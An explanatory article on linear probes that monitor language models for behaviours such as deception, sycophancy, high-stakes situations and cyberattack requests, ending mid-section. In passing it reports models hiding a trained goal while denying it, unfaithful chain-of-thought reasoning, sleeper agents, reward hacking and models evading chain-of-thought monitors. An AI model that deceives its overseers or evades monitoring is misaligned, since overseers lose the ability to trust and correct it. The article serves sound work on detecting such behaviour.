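# Linear probes that detect one behaviour in a language model, and the cost of needing one for each behaviour

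## What is a linear probe, and what does it read?

A linear probe is a small classifier that uses the numbers a neural network computes internally to estimate whether some labelled property is present. In a language model, the property may be a fact about the text, such as its language, or a behaviour, such as deception or help with a cyberattack. The probe does not change the model. Researchers first used probes to study what networks compute at each stage, and AI developers now also use them to monitor models in use.

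### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a series of layers, often several dozen. Each layer adds to the numbers in each token's list, drawing on the lists of earlier tokens. After the last layer, another step converts the list into a score for every token that could come next. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation (many papers write "hidden state" or "representation"). The model's design fixes the list's length, d, commonly at several thousand numbers.

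Each layer mixes in information from earlier tokens, so the activation at the last word of a request can carry information about the whole request. A model with 60 layers produces 60,000 activations for a text of 1,000 tokens, which leaves many to choose from. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, use every token's activation at a single layer in the middle of Google's model.

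### From activation to alarm

The probe has one weight for each of the d numbers in an activation, plus one further number, the bias b. Its score is a weighted sum:

s = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

Suppose activations had only three components. With x = (2, −1, 0.5), w = (1, 0.5, −2) and b = 0.5, the score is 2 − 0.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 1. Training finds the w and b that give high scores to labelled examples of the target behaviour and low scores to the rest.

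Geometrically, w is an arrow in the space of activations, called the probe direction, and the score measures how far an activation lies along it. The probe is called "linear" only because the points that score exactly zero form a flat boundary, which is a line if d is 2 and a plane if d is 3.

A score can be any number, so the sigmoid function, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), maps it to a value between 0 and 1. A score of 0 becomes 0.5, and the score of 1 above becomes 0.73. People treat the result as a probability, but this is justified only for texts that resemble the training examples. The monitor raises an alarm when the result is higher than a threshold τ. For a whole text, the scores of many tokens have to be combined into one, which is called pooling. The plain linear probe in Kramár and colleagues' comparison averages w·x over all tokens, adds b, applies the sigmoid and compares the result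 with τ.

### Ten examples by hand

A probe for deception might score five deceptive texts at 0.95, 0.90, 0.75, 0.60 and 0.40, and five honest texts at 0.80, 0.45, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. Its measured performance depends on the threshold its operator sets, above which a score raises an alarm. The detection rate is the share of deceptive texts that raise an alarm, and the false positive rate is the share of honest texts that do.

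| Threshold | Deceptive texts above it | Detection rate | Honest texts above it | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 2 of 5 | 40% | 0 of 5 | 0% |
| 0.50 | 4 of 5 | 80% | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| 0.35 | 5 of 5 | 100% | 2 of 5 | 40% |

A detection rate therefore means little without the false positive rate that goes with it. The right threshold depends on how bad missed detections are compared with false alarms. Kramár and colleagues chose their thresholds on separate validation data by minimising a weighted sum of the two kinds of error. They gave the most weight to false alarms on ordinary, unrelated traffic, because there is so much of it that even a low false positive rate produces many false alarms. Among a million harmless requests, a rate of 20% produces 200,000 false alarms, and a rate of 1% still produces 10,000.

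AUROC, the most common summary figure, does away with the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one. Here there are 5 × 5 = 25 pairs to check. The texts at 0.95 and 0.90 beat all five honest texts, those at 0.75 and 0.60 beat four each, and the one at 0.40 beats three. That makes 21 wins out of 25, an AUROC of 0.84, where 0.5 would be chance and 1 perfect. (The name stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots detection rate against false positive rate as the threshold moves, and the area under it equals this probability.)

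A probe can become much less useful for monitoring while its AUROC falls only modestly. Suppose the honest text at 0.80 had scored 0.99 instead. The wins would drop from 21 to 19 and the AUROC from 0.84 to 0.76. But an operator who tolerates no false alarms would have to set the threshold above the score of every deceptive text, so the detection rate would fall from 40% to zero.

### From studying networks to watching them

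The method began with image recognition. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) fitted a separate linear classifier to each layer of a trained network to predict what the picture showed. They compared the probes to thermometers placed at many points, and they blocked training signals from flowing back from the probes into the network. In ResNet-50, a widely used image network, the probes' error rate fell from 99% at the input to 31% after the last block of layers, with almost no increases along the way. They also used probes to find a fault in a 128-layer network that they had built with a shortcut around its first half. The network trained well enough, but the probes detected no useful signal in the bypassed half.

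The error falls from layer to layer even though each layer computes only from the previous layer's output, and so cannot add information about the picture. Alain and Bengio explain that the layers change the form of the information. They compare a photograph of a lion with the same file printed as raw code. The printout contains all the information in the photograph, but nobody could quickly spot the lion in it. Similarly, a probe measures how much information a weighted sum can extract from an activation, which may be far less than the activation contains.

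They also pointed out that the labels need not be the network's own classes. A probe trained on the label "this statement is false" instead of "this picture shows a lion" becomes a lie detector. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) lists some later uses in language models: telling true statements from false ones, catching "sleeper agents" (models that someone has trained to misbehave when a trigger appears), and detecting reward hacking, where a model games the scoring of a coding task. Companies then began using probes in production. Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed the misuse probes Google runs in user-facing versions of Gemini. OpenAI added activation classifiers (detectors that read activations, with or without a linear formula) to its safeguards against cyber abuse for GPT-5.6. It also uses them as the first stage of the multistage monitoring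 of its own workloads that it described in August 2026.

### Why a straight line is so often enough

Linear probes can succeed with a flat boundary even though the network's own computation is nonlinear. The usual explanation is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks represent concepts as directions in the space of activations. If a concept adds some multiple α of a fixed vector v to the activation, whatever else the text is about, then a weighted sum along v recovers α, provided that the rest of the activation contributes little in that direction. Much of the hypothesis's appeal comes from older work on word vectors, where "king" minus "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman".

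*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence for and against the hypothesis. Supporting studies found linear directions for sentiment, truthfulness, refusal, sycophancy, and the latitude and longitude of places, across several families of models. Other studies found that the days of the week lie on a circle in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, and that numbers used in addition lie on a spiral in three other models. One study found a linear relation between countries and their capitals but none between companies and their chief executives. This difference correlated with how often the two names occur together in the training data.

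So the strong form of the hypothesis, that networks represent all features as directions, is false. The weak form, that they represent some features this way, is unrefuted only because a defender can always reply that a counterexample was not one of the "some". Lee and colleagues propose a version that can be tested. For a given model, layer, feature and set of data, the feature counts as linearly represented if some choice of weights and bias predicts it with an average error below a stated tolerance. This version splits the hypothesis into a very large number of small claims. Success with one feature in one model is poor evidence about other features or models, so anyone who wants probes for twenty behaviours has twenty such claims to check.

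Theorists have looked for general reasons why linear probes work, rather than relying on case-by-case evidence. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, argue from the architecture. The parts of a language model that pass information onward, including the final step that scores the next token, are themselves weighted sums, so whatever the model extracts through them must lie along directions that stay the same from one context to another. The argument is plausible, but the theorem covers only features that a weighted sum can recover, and it leaves open which behaviours belong to that class. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, prove that under certain conditions, two models with identical output scores have final-layer activations that differ only by a linear change of coordinates and a shift. Linear probes are the simplest useful family of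 probes that carries over under such a change. This is a good reason to try a linear probe first, but it doesn't guarantee that the probe will work. This result and most of the other theory also concern the last layer, whereas experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle of the network, a mismatch that Lee and colleagues list as an open problem.

### What a failed probe leaves open

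To test their argument, Saurez and colleagues trained a small language-model-style network on division in modular arithmetic, with a non-linear final step in place of the usual weighted sum. The network reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same activations reached about 20%, so the activations contained the answer in a form that the probe could not use. In the training runs where the network happened to arrange the numbers in a circle, the linear probe succeeded too.

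Lee and Kondor give a clear example of information that a linear probe cannot read. They embed two hidden values, a and b, each either +1 or −1, in a space of 64 dimensions, and test whether a probe can tell if a equals b. The four combinations can be pictured as the corners of a square. The two "equal" corners are diagonally opposite each other, as are the two "unequal" corners, so no straight line separates the pairs. The linear probe scored 0.501, which is chance, while a quadratic probe, which can also use products of components, scored 1.000.

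Sometimes a probe is inaccurate because of how its labels are defined. Lee and colleagues describe a small model trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes for "black stone" against "white stone" were only 62–75% accurate. When researchers relabelled the same squares as "my stone" and "your stone", from the point of view of the player to move, accuracy at the fourth layer rose to 99%.

A linear probe can also fail because it is applied to the wrong token. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to predict a model's final multiple-choice answer from its activations partway through a long stretch of written reasoning. Linear probes on single tokens stayed near chance at every layer. Attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token's activations before combining them, succeeded, presumably because the relevant information is at a few tokens whose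 positions vary from text to text.

If a linear probe fails, that only rules out reading those particular labels linearly at that location in the model. Success is not conclusive either, because the probe may be reading activations that the model never uses to produce its output, or detecting something that tends to accompany the behaviour rather than the behaviour itself.

### Why not just read the text?

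Instead of using a probe, one can have a second language model read what the first one writes. Many current models write out a chain of thought, or intermediate reasoning, before they answer, but it can leave out what drove the answer. In 2025, Anthropic tested for this by adding hints to exam questions and checking whether the written reasoning mentioned a hint that the model had used. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. Young repeated the test on 12 openly available reasoning models and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. The exact values are uncertain, because Young found in earlier work that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 answers gave overall rates almost 13 percentage points apart.

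Activations can provide some of the information missing from written reasoning. In 215 of 522 responses by DeepSeek-R1 to general-knowledge questions, Boppana and colleagues' attention probe assigned at least 90% probability to the model's eventual answer throughout its reasoning, starting at the first step, while the model continued to weigh the options in writing. This pattern mostly disappeared on a set of graduate-level science questions, where the probe and a monitor that read the text improved roughly together. Written reasoning seems to be most informative when the model needs it to reach the answer.

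Hollinsworth and colleagues constructed a case in which the text doesn't help to detect a lie. Two models deny having a hidden goal, but one of them was trained to have it. With the chain of thought removed, their transcripts have the same structure. The probe separated the two sets of activations with an AUROC of 0.995, and caught 94% of the lies at a false positive rate of 3%. It was a small neural network that uses many layers and tokens together, rather than a linear probe, so the result shows that the activations contain information that distinguishes the two models, but not whether a weighted sum could find it.

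In September 2026, OpenAI reported that models in its GPT-6 Astra class could evade its chain-of-thought monitors under adversarial conditions. The finding rests largely on tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade the monitors, but the company took it as a sign that it needs auditing methods that go beyond the chain of thought.

Reading activations also takes little extra computation for whoever runs the model, though customers who receive only text have no access to them. Kramár and colleagues note that checking every conversation with a second model of similar ability could double the cost of the service. The monitored model already computes its activations to produce its reply, so a linear probe adds only one multiplication and one addition per component for each token it reads.

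## How is a probe for one behaviour built?

Nearly all the work in using a probe goes into building it, and most of that work goes into the training examples rather than the formula for computing the direction. The builder must decide what counts as the behaviour, collect examples with and without it, choose which tokens and which layer to read, compute a direction, choose a pooling rule, and check the probe on texts unlike the training examples.

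Researchers usually study one or two of these choices at a time, each on their own model and data, so it is hard to tell whether a choice suits the behaviour or only the dataset. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, applied one procedure to three behaviours on one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small open model from Meta with 32 layers. The three are deception, sycophancy (going along with a user's mistaken belief instead of correcting it) and high-stakes situations, in which a model's answer could have serious real-world consequences. High stakes are a property of the conversation rather than the model's behaviour, but researchers build probes for them in the same way.

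### Deciding what counts as the behaviour

A probe for deception learns whatever separates the positive examples from the negative ones in its labelled training data. The positive examples therefore serve as the definition of deception, even if the accompanying paper describes the behaviour differently.

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) defined their target unusually carefully. They trained probes to tell true statements from false ones, and limited "truth" to simple, uncontroversial facts, such as whether a city is in a given country. They excluded lies about one's opinions and cases where a model gives a wrong answer because the user asked for one. A model can also produce a false statement by mistake, so even a perfect probe for false statements would be a poor lie detector for monitoring.

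Vaguer behaviours need a judge to label the examples. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, had GPT-4o rate the stakes of each text, and its own confidence, from 1 to 10. They discarded texts with stakes rated 4 to 7 or confidence below 8, which left two clearly separated classes. They filtered their test sets in the same way, so their results describe clear cases, while a monitor in use will also have to classify unclear ones. They acknowledge that a probe trained on these labels may learn what GPT-4o rates as high-stakes, although human annotators mostly agreed with its ratings.

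### Contrastive pairs

Most builders collect their examples in contrastive pairs, which are alike except that one example shows the target behaviour. If the pair's activations are c + v and c, where c stands for everything the examples share, subtracting the second from the first leaves v, the contribution of the behaviour. Real pairs never match this closely, and how closely they match varies across Bajwa and Poesio's three training sets.

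| Behaviour | Example with the behaviour | Matching example without it | Part the probe reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | The system prompt describes a deceptive assistant. The user asks for a fact, and the reply starts "The planet Pluto was reclassified as" | The same text, but the system prompt describes an honest assistant | The unfinished reply |
| High-stakes situation | A user wants help assessing the risk that a dam will fail, and adds that lives are at stake | A user wants ideas for the features of a new park | The user's message |
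| Sycophancy | A self-described geography professor believes that Bishkek is in Germany, and the reply agrees | The same message, but the reply places Bishkek in Kyrgyzstan | The reply |

The deception pairs are the most closely matched. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception in AI, devised their format. Bajwa and Poesio took 306 true facts and cut the last five words from each, so that the sentence could still end truthfully or falsely. The model only read this text and wrote none of it. The high-stakes pairs are much less closely matched. The dam and park examples have little in common beyond being requests for help with a public project, and any difference between the two texts can affect the probe's direction.

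A probe trained to detect sycophancy may learn to detect agreement instead. Bajwa and Poesio therefore made 29% of their negative examples replies that agree with a professor who is right. A probe that detects only agreement will misclassify these as sycophantic.

McKenzie and colleagues, whose data Bajwa and Poesio reused for high stakes, had a similar problem with words. When they asked GPT-4o for high- and low-stakes messages, it conveyed the stakes through a few telltale words. They then had it write situations first and messages afterwards, in four languages and several lengths and tones, so that none of these would correlate with the label. They also trained a classifier that only counts words and removed the examples it could classify by words such as "minor" or "trivial". This check takes little work and is worth copying, although they later found that some telltale words remained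 in the data.

Marks and Tegmark addressed a subtler feature that correlates with truth. In true sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France", the two names are closely associated, so a probe could do very well by detecting the association instead of truth. Negation reverses the correlation, since "The city of Paris is not in France" contains the same associated names but is false. When a probe is trained on statements together with their negations, association no longer predicts truth, and this training improved accuracy on other datasets. Most of the improvement was on other sentences containing "not", but adding "x is smaller than y" statements to "x is larger than y" statements also helped on datasets that looked nothing like either.

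### Which tokens to read

Bajwa and Poesio leave the system prompt out of the deception probe's input because it contains the label. A probe with access to the word "deceptive" in the instructions would separate the two classes perfectly and learn nothing useful. The activations over the Pluto fragment still depend on the instructions that precede it, and because the fragment is identical in both versions, any difference between its activations must come from those instructions. That difference may reflect an intention to finish the sentence falsely or only the fact that the prompt asked for deception, and comparing these pairs cannot show which.

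By the same reasoning, probes for the other behaviours read different tokens. Sycophancy is a relation between a reply and an earlier claim, but the probe reads only the reply because the activations there already carry the claim as context. Evidence of the stakes can appear anywhere in a message, so the stakes probe reads every word. It skips only the formatting markers that the chat template adds around each message. These markers were identical in both classes and made up 53% of the tokens in a training example, so including them diluted any signal from the words.

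Marks and Tegmark chose their token by experiment. They gave LLaMA-2-13B a prompt that ended with the false statement that Chicago is in Canada, and asked whether the statement was true. They then ran the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", and copied activations from the second run into the first, one token and one layer at a time. If a copied activation pushed the model's answer from false towards true, that activation evidently mattered. The activations that mattered fell into three groups: those over the city's name, those over the statement's last word and its full stop, and those at the very end of the prompt, where the model forms its answer. Marks and Tegmark chose the full stop because activations at the last word sometimes grouped by the word itself, so that all statements ending in "China" clustered together whether they were true or not.

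### Choosing the layer

The usual way to choose a layer is to try them all. Bajwa and Poesio did this with cross-validation. They split the training pairs into five parts, fitted a simple probe on four, measured its AUROC on the fifth, and repeated this until each part had been used for testing. They kept both members of a pair in the same part, because otherwise the probe would be tested on near-copies of its training examples. They did this for all 32 layers and chose the earliest layer with the highest average AUROC.

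The selected layers were 12 for deception (AUROC 1.000), 20 for high stakes (0.949) and 19 for sycophancy (0.940). *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) likewise reports that truth probes were most accurate in the middle layers of every model it covers, and McKenzie and colleagues chose layer 31 of 80 in the largest Llama-3.3 model.

Bajwa and Poesio suggest that more complex behaviours need more layers. In their data, deception is a single contrast between two personas, while sycophancy requires combining what the reply says with whether the claim was true, and stakes depend on a whole situation. They may be right, but the choice of layer 12 for deception is weak evidence. The deception probe scored at least 0.996 at every layer from 11 to 20, and layer 12 was chosen partly because the selection rule favours early layers. Judging by the training data alone, a single layer around 19 or 20 would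 have served all three behaviours nearly as well.

A probe can also combine many layers, which avoids having to choose one. Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, fitted a separate linear probe to nearly every layer, then fitted a second linear classifier to all the probes' scores. The drawback is that the combined probe has to read dozens of layers at once.

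### Two ways to fit the direction

The simplest fit needs no training. Take the mean activation of the positive examples, μ⁺, and the mean of the negative ones, μ⁻, and subtract:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

The score of a new activation x is θ·x. A natural threshold is the midpoint between the scores of the two means, τ = θ·(μ⁺ + μ⁻)/2. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) uses this threshold for probes that detect true and false medical answers. Marks and Tegmark call this kind of probe "mass-mean", and others call it "difference of means".

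Logistic regression searches for the weights instead. Let yᵢ be 1 for a positive example and 0 for a negative one, and let pᵢ = σ(w·xᵢ + b) be the probe's output for it. Training looks for the w and b that minimise

−Σᵢ [ yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ) ] + (λ/2)‖w‖²

The sum is large when the probe gives a low output to a positive example or a high output to a negative one. The last term, the regularisation, penalises long weight vectors, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Probes need regularisation because activations have so many components. Llama-3.1-8B's activations have 4,096, while Bajwa and Poesio's deception set leaves about 490 examples for training. With more components than examples, some flat boundary will almost always separate the two classes perfectly, even if the labels are random. Following Apollo Research, Bajwa and Poesio set λ to 10, and first rescaled every component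 to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 so that the penalty treats all components alike.

The two fits can disagree. Suppose, for example, that activations have two components and the training set has three deceptive and three honest examples. The deceptive examples average (5, 4) and the honest ones (1, 2), so the difference of means is θ = (4, 2). The two means have scores of 28 and 8, so the threshold is halfway between them, at 18.

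| Activation | Label | Difference of means: 4x₁ + 2x₂ | Logistic regression, no penalty: 3x₁ − x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 2) | deceptive | 20 | 10 |
| (5, 5) | deceptive | 30 | 10 |
| (6, 5) | deceptive | 34 | 13 |
| (0, 1) | honest | 2 | −1 |
| (1, 1) | honest | 6 | 2 |
| (2, 4) | honest | 16 | 2 |
| Threshold | | 18 | 6 |
| (3, 4) | new | 20: alarm | 5: no alarm |

Both fits classify all six training examples correctly, but they put the new activation in opposite classes. When a flat boundary can separate the classes and there is no penalty, logistic regression approaches the direction with the widest gap between the nearest examples on either side. Here that direction is (3, −1), with the threshold halfway between 10 and 2.

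The difference of means uses only the class averages, and it gives the second component a positive weight because deceptive examples score higher on it on average. Logistic regression gives it a negative weight because within each class the two components tend to rise together, as they would if some unrelated feature, such as the topic, raised both. The negative weight in effect subtracts the part of the first component that the second one predicts. Marks and Tegmark describe this as a weakness if the aim is to find the direction along which the model represents truth, because correcting for the unrelated feature tilts the fit away from that direction. The tilt is useful for classification as long as new texts have the same mixture of features.

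Marks and Tegmark offer a correction that gives the difference of means the same advantage. It replaces θ·x with θᵀΣ⁻¹x, where Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each component varies within the classes and how much the components vary together. In the example, the direction becomes (18, −8) and the threshold becomes 30. The new activation scores 22, which is below the threshold, so the corrected probe doesn't flag it either. Marks and Tegmark apply the correction only when the test texts come from the same source as the training texts, and use the plain version otherwise.

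A heavily regularised logistic regression is close to a mass-mean probe. When λ is very large, the penalty keeps w close to zero, so with classes of equal size every pᵢ stays close to one half. The fit then adds the activations of positive examples to w and subtracts those of negative examples with nearly equal weight, so w points approximately along the difference of means.

Logistic regression and difference of means detect behaviours about equally well in tests, with logistic regression often slightly ahead. *How Context Shapes Truth* found logistic regression among the most accurate of four methods, with difference of means reasonable and a small neural network weaker. Marks and Tegmark found that difference of means did worse on the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2 and about equally well on the larger ones. But the direction that best detects a behaviour need not be the one that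 most affects what the model does. When Marks and Tegmark added each probe's direction to the activations of false statements, difference of means closed 77% of the gap between how the model treated false and true statements, in one setting with the 13-billion-parameter model, while logistic regression closed 13%. Bajwa and Poesio saw the same tendency for deception and high stakes but not for sycophancy.

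### Pooling over tokens

The fits above score one activation, and a reply has many. The last of them draws on the whole text. According to *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), however, it holds that information in compressed and filtered form, and combining positions can recover a signal that none of them keeps in full. For a text of T tokens with activations x₁ to x_T, the three basic rules are:

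- Last token: s = w·x_T
- Mean: s = (1/T) Σₜ w·xₜ
- Attention: s = Σₜ aₜ (v·xₜ), with aₜ = exp(q·xₜ) / Σⱼ exp(q·xⱼ)

The bias b is left out here. With the mean rule, averaging the scores gives the same result as scoring the average activation, so the builder can average the activations first and fit the probe on one vector per text. The attention rule has two learned vectors. The vector v scores each token for the behaviour, as w does, and q determines how much each token counts. The weights aₜ are positive and add up to 1. Because these weights depend on the activations, an attention probe is no longer linear, although most papers treat it as a close relative of linear probes.

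If four tokens have behaviour scores of 0, 0, 4 and 0, the last-token rule gives 0 and the mean gives 1. If q·x is 3 for the third token and 0 for the others, the attention rule gives that token a weight of about 0.87 and produces a score of about 3.5. Attention comes closest to the third token's score in this example, but it has twice as many numbers to learn. McKenzie and colleagues found that the mean performed best on small training sets and that attention needed more data to match it.

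They also found that last-token pooling performed consistently poorly on high-stakes conversations. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, compared the rules on two collections of text-classification datasets. The mean usually beat the last token on one collection and lost to it on the other, while attention mostly did about as well as the better of the two. Hazenoot and colleagues found no single best rule either. Other rules, such as the moving averages that Kramár and colleagues list, matter most for very long inputs, where a plain average can dilute the signal from a few informative tokens.

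### Testing on data of another kind

Bajwa and Poesio tested five combinations of fit and pooling for each behaviour, first on held-out examples of the same kind as the training data and then on different data. For deception, the different data were 371 role-play scenarios in which a character has a reason to lie, such as a student who needs an extension. Each scenario had an honest and a deceptive answer. For high stakes, they were 2,984 real conversations of several turns. For sycophancy, they were examples about professors with wrong beliefs about arithmetic, in the same template as before. Each cell in the table gives the AUROC on the same kind of data, then on the different data.

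| Fit and pooling | Deception | High stakes | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, last token | 0.948 / 0.669 | 0.885 / 0.687 | 0.976 / 0.879 |
| Difference of means, mean | 1.000 / 0.654 | 0.962 / 0.737 | 0.928 / 0.802 |
| Logistic regression, last token | 0.996 / 0.554 | 0.968 / 0.686 | 0.975 / 0.847 |
| Logistic regression, mean | 1.000 / 0.706 | 0.993 / 0.774 | 0.970 / 0.825 |
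| Logistic regression, attention | 1.000 / 0.657 | 0.996 / 0.755 | 0.974 / 0.861 |

On the different data, logistic regression with mean pooling performed best for deception and high stakes, and difference of means on the last token performed best for sycophancy. The sycophancy replies follow a template and differ only in the answer at the end, so averaging over the whole reply dilutes that difference. Evidence of high stakes is spread over a conversation, and the two last-token probes performed worst there. The best pooling rule seems to depend on where the evidence is in the text, which depends as much on how the dataset was written as on the behaviour.

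The margins between the best probes are small, and their confidence intervals overlap. The drop from familiar to unfamiliar data is much larger and hard to predict. Three deception probes scored 1.000 on held-out training-style examples, so that test gave no basis for choosing between them or for expecting scores of 0.654 to 0.706 on role-play. Detection rates fall even further. At a false positive rate of 1%, the attention probe for high stakes detected 94% of cases in the familiar data and 7% in the real conversations.

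How much a probe's score drops on new data depends on how much those data differ from its training data. In Bajwa and Poesio's second deception test, which had 54 examples, the answers were identical and only the system prompt differed, as in training. Four of the five probes scored above 0.95. The arithmetic test for sycophancy is also close to its training data, which probably partly explains its better scores.

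Even those scores are hard to interpret, because the probes' performance on genuine agreements was not checked separately. Of the negative examples, 71% are corrections and 29% are genuine agreements. A probe that detected only agreement would rank every sycophantic reply above the corrections and tie it with the genuine agreements, giving an AUROC of 0.855 if ties count as half. The best probe scored 0.976 on familiar data, so it must have learned more than agreement there. On arithmetic it scored 0.879, which is barely better than detecting agreement alone if that set has the same share of genuine agreements.

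Other groups have done much better on the same tests with larger models. McKenzie and colleagues' attention probe reached about 0.96 on the conversations where Bajwa and Poesio's reached 0.755. Bajwa and Poesio think model size is the most plausible reason, since their model had 8 billion parameters and the other groups' had 70 billion. But size is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because McKenzie and colleagues' average over all test sets fell only from 0.916 to 0.887 when they used an 8-billion-parameter model. Bajwa and Poesio also trained on a subset of the same examples, removed the template markers and ran the model in a compressed 8-bit form, and any of these might have contributed.

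### How many labels it takes

The training sets so far range from about 300 pairs to 1,500 examples per class. Fewer examples can be enough for an easy concept. Hazenoot and colleagues trained probes on four models to detect whether sentences from company reports and news concern environmental, social or governance matters, which gave twelve combinations of topic and model. Probes trained on 100 labelled sentences were at least as accurate as asking the model in eight of the twelve combinations, and probes trained on 250 were at least as accurate in eleven.

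Labelled examples from the setting where a probe will be used improve it more than others do. McKenzie and colleagues trained a probe on synthetic messages, then markedly improved it by adding just 32 labelled examples of the kind it would face, half of them high-stakes. With more of these examples, the probe outperformed their best prompted language model, and the synthetic data still helped when they had 256 of them.

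Safety researchers may be unable to collect even 32 positive examples of the behaviours that worry them most. A model that deceives rarely, or only when it is unlikely to get caught, will produce a few confirmed cases and a very large number of harmless texts. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, a NeurIPS 2025 workshop paper, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether the harmless texts can make up for the shortage of positive examples. They trained probes on 1 to 10 positives, with either an equal number of negatives or all the negatives they had.

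They used two tasks. In the first, probes on Gemma-2-9b had to detect spam emails, with up to 1,750 negative examples. In the second, probes on Llama-3.3-70B had to detect dishonest answers, with 340. The dishonest answers come from MASK, a benchmark that asks a model a neutral question and then pressures it to answer differently. In both tasks, they kept only examples where the model had shown it could give the right answer, so that the model's ignorance would not cause the probes' errors. They gave the two classes equal total weight when training the linear probes, so that the larger class would not dominate. With 5 positives and 1,750 negatives, for example, each positive counts as much as 350 negatives.

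The extra negatives helped. The table gives the average gain over balanced training for the five best probes, first in AUROC and then in the detection rate at a 1% false positive rate.

| Test data | 1 to 10 positives | 50 to 150 positives |
|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | +0.045 / +9.3 points | 0.000 / +1.5 points |
| Dishonest answers | +0.055 / +3.4 points | +0.007 / +4.1 points |
| Spam text messages (probe trained on emails) | +0.012 / −3.1 points | −0.011 / −5.9 points |

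Presumably the extra negatives help because they show what ordinary activations look like and how they vary, which a handful of examples cannot. With 50 positives, most of the gain in AUROC disappears. In the last row, where the probe moved from emails to text messages, the extra negatives slightly lowered the detection rate, perhaps because they had fitted the probe to ordinary emails in particular.

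Tyagi and Heimersheim also had GPT-4o-mini write additional spam from the few real examples. Adding one synthetic email per real one worked best for the five best probes. It raised AUROC by 0.026 and the detection rate by 10.4 points, about as much as doubling the real examples would have. Averaged over all 13 probe types, tripling the set worked best. Performance got worse at ten or twenty times the original number, especially for probes that started with very few real examples. They suspect that these probes were learning GPT-4o-mini's style. Some of the synthetic emails were also very similar when they read them.

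The results don't fully support the paper's title, for reasons the authors acknowledge. Spam is an easy concept for a modern language model, and success in detecting it doesn't guarantee success with a new and complicated form of misbehaviour. The authors also probed only one layer per model. Synthetic positive examples depend on a generator that understands the behaviour, and if only the misbehaving system can write convincing ones, their quality is hard to check. One hopeful sign was that probes on larger Qwen3 models tended to need fewer positive examples, though with exceptions.

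A few confirmed cases and many harmless texts are enough to start a probe, at least for a concept that the model represents clearly, but testing it takes more confirmed cases. A detection rate measured on ten positives can only change in steps of ten percentage points, and any cases held back for testing are lost to training. Tyagi and Heimersheim trained on all of their cases and fixed the settings in advance. They could measure the result only because spam and the MASK answers come with plenty of further labelled examples. Somebody with ten real cases of a model plotting against its developers would have no further examples to test on, and would face the same shortage with every additional behaviour.

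## How well does a probe detect the behaviour it was trained for?

Three studies tested probes with thousands of labelled examples instead of a handful. The probes were meant to detect high-stakes conversations, requests for help with cyberattacks, and attempts to get a model to explain how to make weapons of mass destruction. In each study, the best probes performed nearly as well as a separate language model doing the same job, using a tiny fraction of the compute. The plain linear probe with mean pooling failed almost completely on very long texts, more because of the pooling than the probe direction.

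### High-stakes conversations

McKenzie and colleagues trained their high-stakes probes on about 8,000 synthetic messages and tested them on six existing datasets. These contain conversations about harmful requests, assistants that call software tools, medical reports, doctor-patient conversations, social media posts about mental health, and prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. GPT-4o labelled these texts too, and the test sets have equal numbers of high- and low-stakes cases.

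The probes' AUROC was above 0.99 on held-out synthetic messages. On the six other datasets, the attention probe on Llama-3.3-70B averaged 0.916, about as good as monitors built from language models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. The strongest monitor was Llama-3.3-70B itself, prompted to classify each text. Its average AUROC is 0.929 in one part of the paper and 0.970 in another.

At a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe detected 43% of the high-stakes cases and the best language model detected 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither should be used alone where an alarm directly affects a user. They suggest using the probe as a first filter, where a false positive rate of 20–40% may be acceptable because an alarm only triggers a closer check.

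The probe's performance also varied widely between datasets, which the average doesn't show. On the mental health posts, it did worse than nearly all the language models. It raised false alarms on very short posts such as "What's the schedule?", but McKenzie and colleagues say they don't know why it did so badly overall. On the tool-use data, it missed cases whose stakes depend on the setting. For example, a request for a stock price is usually routine, but not when the assistant supplies live data to a trading company.

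Some of the errors may be in the labels. When the researchers rated a sample of the texts themselves, they agreed with GPT-4o on 87% of them and with each other on only 78%. A detector that reproduced GPT-4o's labels perfectly would still disagree with people fairly often.

The difference in computation is much larger than the difference in accuracy. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that the attention probe needs about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token. An 8-billion-parameter language model needs about 16 billion, a million times as many, and Llama-3.3-70B needs about 140 billion. The estimate leaves out the computation used to produce the activations and for training.

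### Cyberattacks and a weighted error

Kramár and colleagues trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, partly because such requests can look very similar to requests for help preventing an attack, and both resemble ordinary programming questions. The probes read the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash on the user's input, before the model replies.

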